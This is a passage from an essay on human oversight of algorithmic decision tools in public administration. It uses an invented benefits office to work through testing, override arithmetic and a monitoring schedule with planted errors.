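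The agency would also test human review, first in laboratory experiments with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use the tool. It would publish its justification and could not use the tool until a public review had approved it. After adoption, it would keep monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities, because there is evidence that judges' use of algorithms can change over time.

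The invented benefits office could run a small version of this test with 200 closed cases whose correct outcome is well established. Suppose its officials get 88% right alone, the tool gets 92% right alone, and officials using the tool get 90% right. This would suggest that the tool improves the officials' decisions and that their review makes the tool's results slightly worse. But two-point differences in 200 cases could easily be due to chance, so the office would need a much larger sample before drawing either conclusion. Officials in an experiment also have no queue and know that someone is watching. A good result would therefore show that they can oversee the tool, but the office would need later monitoring to find out whether they still do so in their daily work.

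Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, explains that governments find human oversight attractive despite its weaknesses because it fits existing legal procedures and because digital records can easily prove that a person pressed a button or ticked a box. Koulu warns that oversight may become "an empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone's rights. The tick box at Revenue NSW shows how little such proof can mean. The measures in the invented office could also become empty procedures if managers count only completed courses and signed forms. Counting the planted errors that officials catch is better, because officials can't get a good result through attendance alone.

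### The case for individual review, and overrides that do harm

A tool that passes every test can still be wrong about a particular person. If 5% of the invented office's recommendations are wrong, the tool recommends stopping 60 payments a month that should continue. The office can estimate this number by testing the tool before adoption, but it can't learn which families the mistakes will affect. The best reason to keep individual review is that an official who reads a letter from a hospital may recognise one of these mistakes.

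Some cases are unusual in ways nobody could have written into the rules. Koulu argues that human discretion brings proportionality and common sense to legal decisions and helps prevent gross miscarriages of justice. People also want someone to hear them. Koulu cites the philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy's argument that pauses and other apparent inefficiencies in legal procedure may give decision-makers the room they need to use discretion. An agency that removes every delay may therefore leave officials no time to reconsider.

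Green also accepts that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context. He mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But he objects to treating human review as enough to make a bad tool safe. The two positions are compatible, because an agency can demand good evidence for a tool and still let an official override it.

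Overrides can nevertheless reduce accuracy. Suppose officials in the invented office catch 60% of the 60 wrong recommendations, or 36 a month. If rejecting a correct recommendation is as bad as accepting a wrong one, their overrides do more good than harm only if they reject fewer than 36 of the 1,140 correct recommendations, or about 3.2%. If the tool improves until only 1% of its recommendations are wrong, and officials still catch 60% of those, the limit falls to about 0.6%. In general, if the tool's error rate is *e* and officials catch a share *c* of its errors, overrides do more good than harm only if officials reject less than *ce* / (1 − *e*) of the correct recommendations.

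But the mistakes aren't equally serious. Wrongly stopping a payment can leave a family without food, while wrongly continuing it costs the state money that it may recover. If the first mistake is five times as bad, officials could reject up to 180 correct recommendations a month, nearly 16%, before doing more harm than good. This supports giving officials wide freedom to continue a payment, but the office should require a second person's agreement to stop one when the tool has found nothing wrong.

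Accuracy also can't settle a case that the law leaves to an official's discretion. The tool may be right that a claimant missed an appointment, but stopping the payment may still be unfair. If tests show that officials make more mistakes than they correct on a factual question, such as the date of a flight, the office should improve the evidence and restrict overrides on that question. The official should still decide what to do about the facts, unless the legislature changes the law.

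### A review schedule for the invented benefits tool

The office can combine these measures into one schedule. The thresholds are invented, so a real office would have to choose its own before it started using the tool.

| When | What the office checks | What happens if there is a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | Time per review and number of reviews per official; 24 planted errors; 60 blind files; 60 rechecked acceptances; a sample of written reasons | If officials catch fewer than 16 planted errors or the average review takes less than 15 minutes, the office sends fewer cases for review and continues the other payments |
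| Every year | The tool alone, officials alone and officials with the tool, on a fresh set of closed cases; overrides and errors for different groups of claimants; each official's training; an outside audit | If the tool no longer improves decisions, staff may use it only to choose which files to open first; officials who haven't kept up their practice lose their authority to approve stoppages until they have |
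| When the law changes | Whether the software, forms and training cases match the new wording, before it takes effect | The office suspends every stoppage the change affects until officials can apply the new law |
| When someone proposes a new use | The new decision, population and consequence; the tool's errors on the new cases; whether officials can recognise those errors | The new use doesn't start, and officials' authority for the old use doesn't cover it |
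| When a key person leaves | Who else can explain the thresholds; whether the successor has handled difficult cases and proposed changes; how many cases the remaining team can review | The office makes no changes to those thresholds until a second person understands them, and cuts the number of stoppages to match the smaller team |

A team that normally catches 80% of planted errors would catch fewer than 16 out of 24 by chance about once every 28 months, so the monthly threshold shouldn't cause many false alarms. The office should also recheck the training cases after a software update, since the new version may make different mistakes. If officials override the tool often and are usually right, the office should repair the tool rather than praise the review.

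Someone outside the team should run the schedule and have the authority to end stoppages. The team's manager has to clear the queue, and when an official leaves, the 53 hours of training and checks are the easiest thing to cut.
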